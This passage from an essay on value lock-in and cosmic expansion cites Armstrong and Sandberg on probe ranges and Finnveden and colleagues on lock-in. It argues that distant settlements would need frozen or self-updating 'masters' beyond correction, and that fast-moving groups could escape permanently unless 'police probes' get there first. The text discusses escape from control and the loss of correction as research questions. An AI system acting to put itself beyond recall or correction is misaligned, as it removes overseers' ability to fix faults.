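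Probes have a shorter range than signals. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that probes launched at half the speed of light could reach about 116 million galaxies, and probes launched at 99% of it about 4 billion. The most distant galaxies reachable at the higher speed are now some 13 billion light years away.

If dark energy stays constant, a settlement in such a galaxy will eventually be out of reach. Nothing sent from home more than about nine billion years from now will ever arrive in a galaxy that is now ten billion light years away. Nine billion years is less than 1% of a trillion years. The settlement could follow central rulings at first, but would later have to freeze its master or update it alone. Finnveden and colleagues think that distance is compatible with lock-in, provided that every expedition sets out with stable values. A frozen master could meet that condition, but nobody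 at home could correct a fault that appeared after contact ended.

Expansion also makes some escapes irreversible. Armstrong and Sandberg point out that a group leaving fast enough for a distant galaxy could get too far ahead to ever be caught. To prevent this, a ruling group would have to get there first by sending "police probes" to most of the reachable universe. Those probes would need their own master copies, and many would end up where no recall could reach them.
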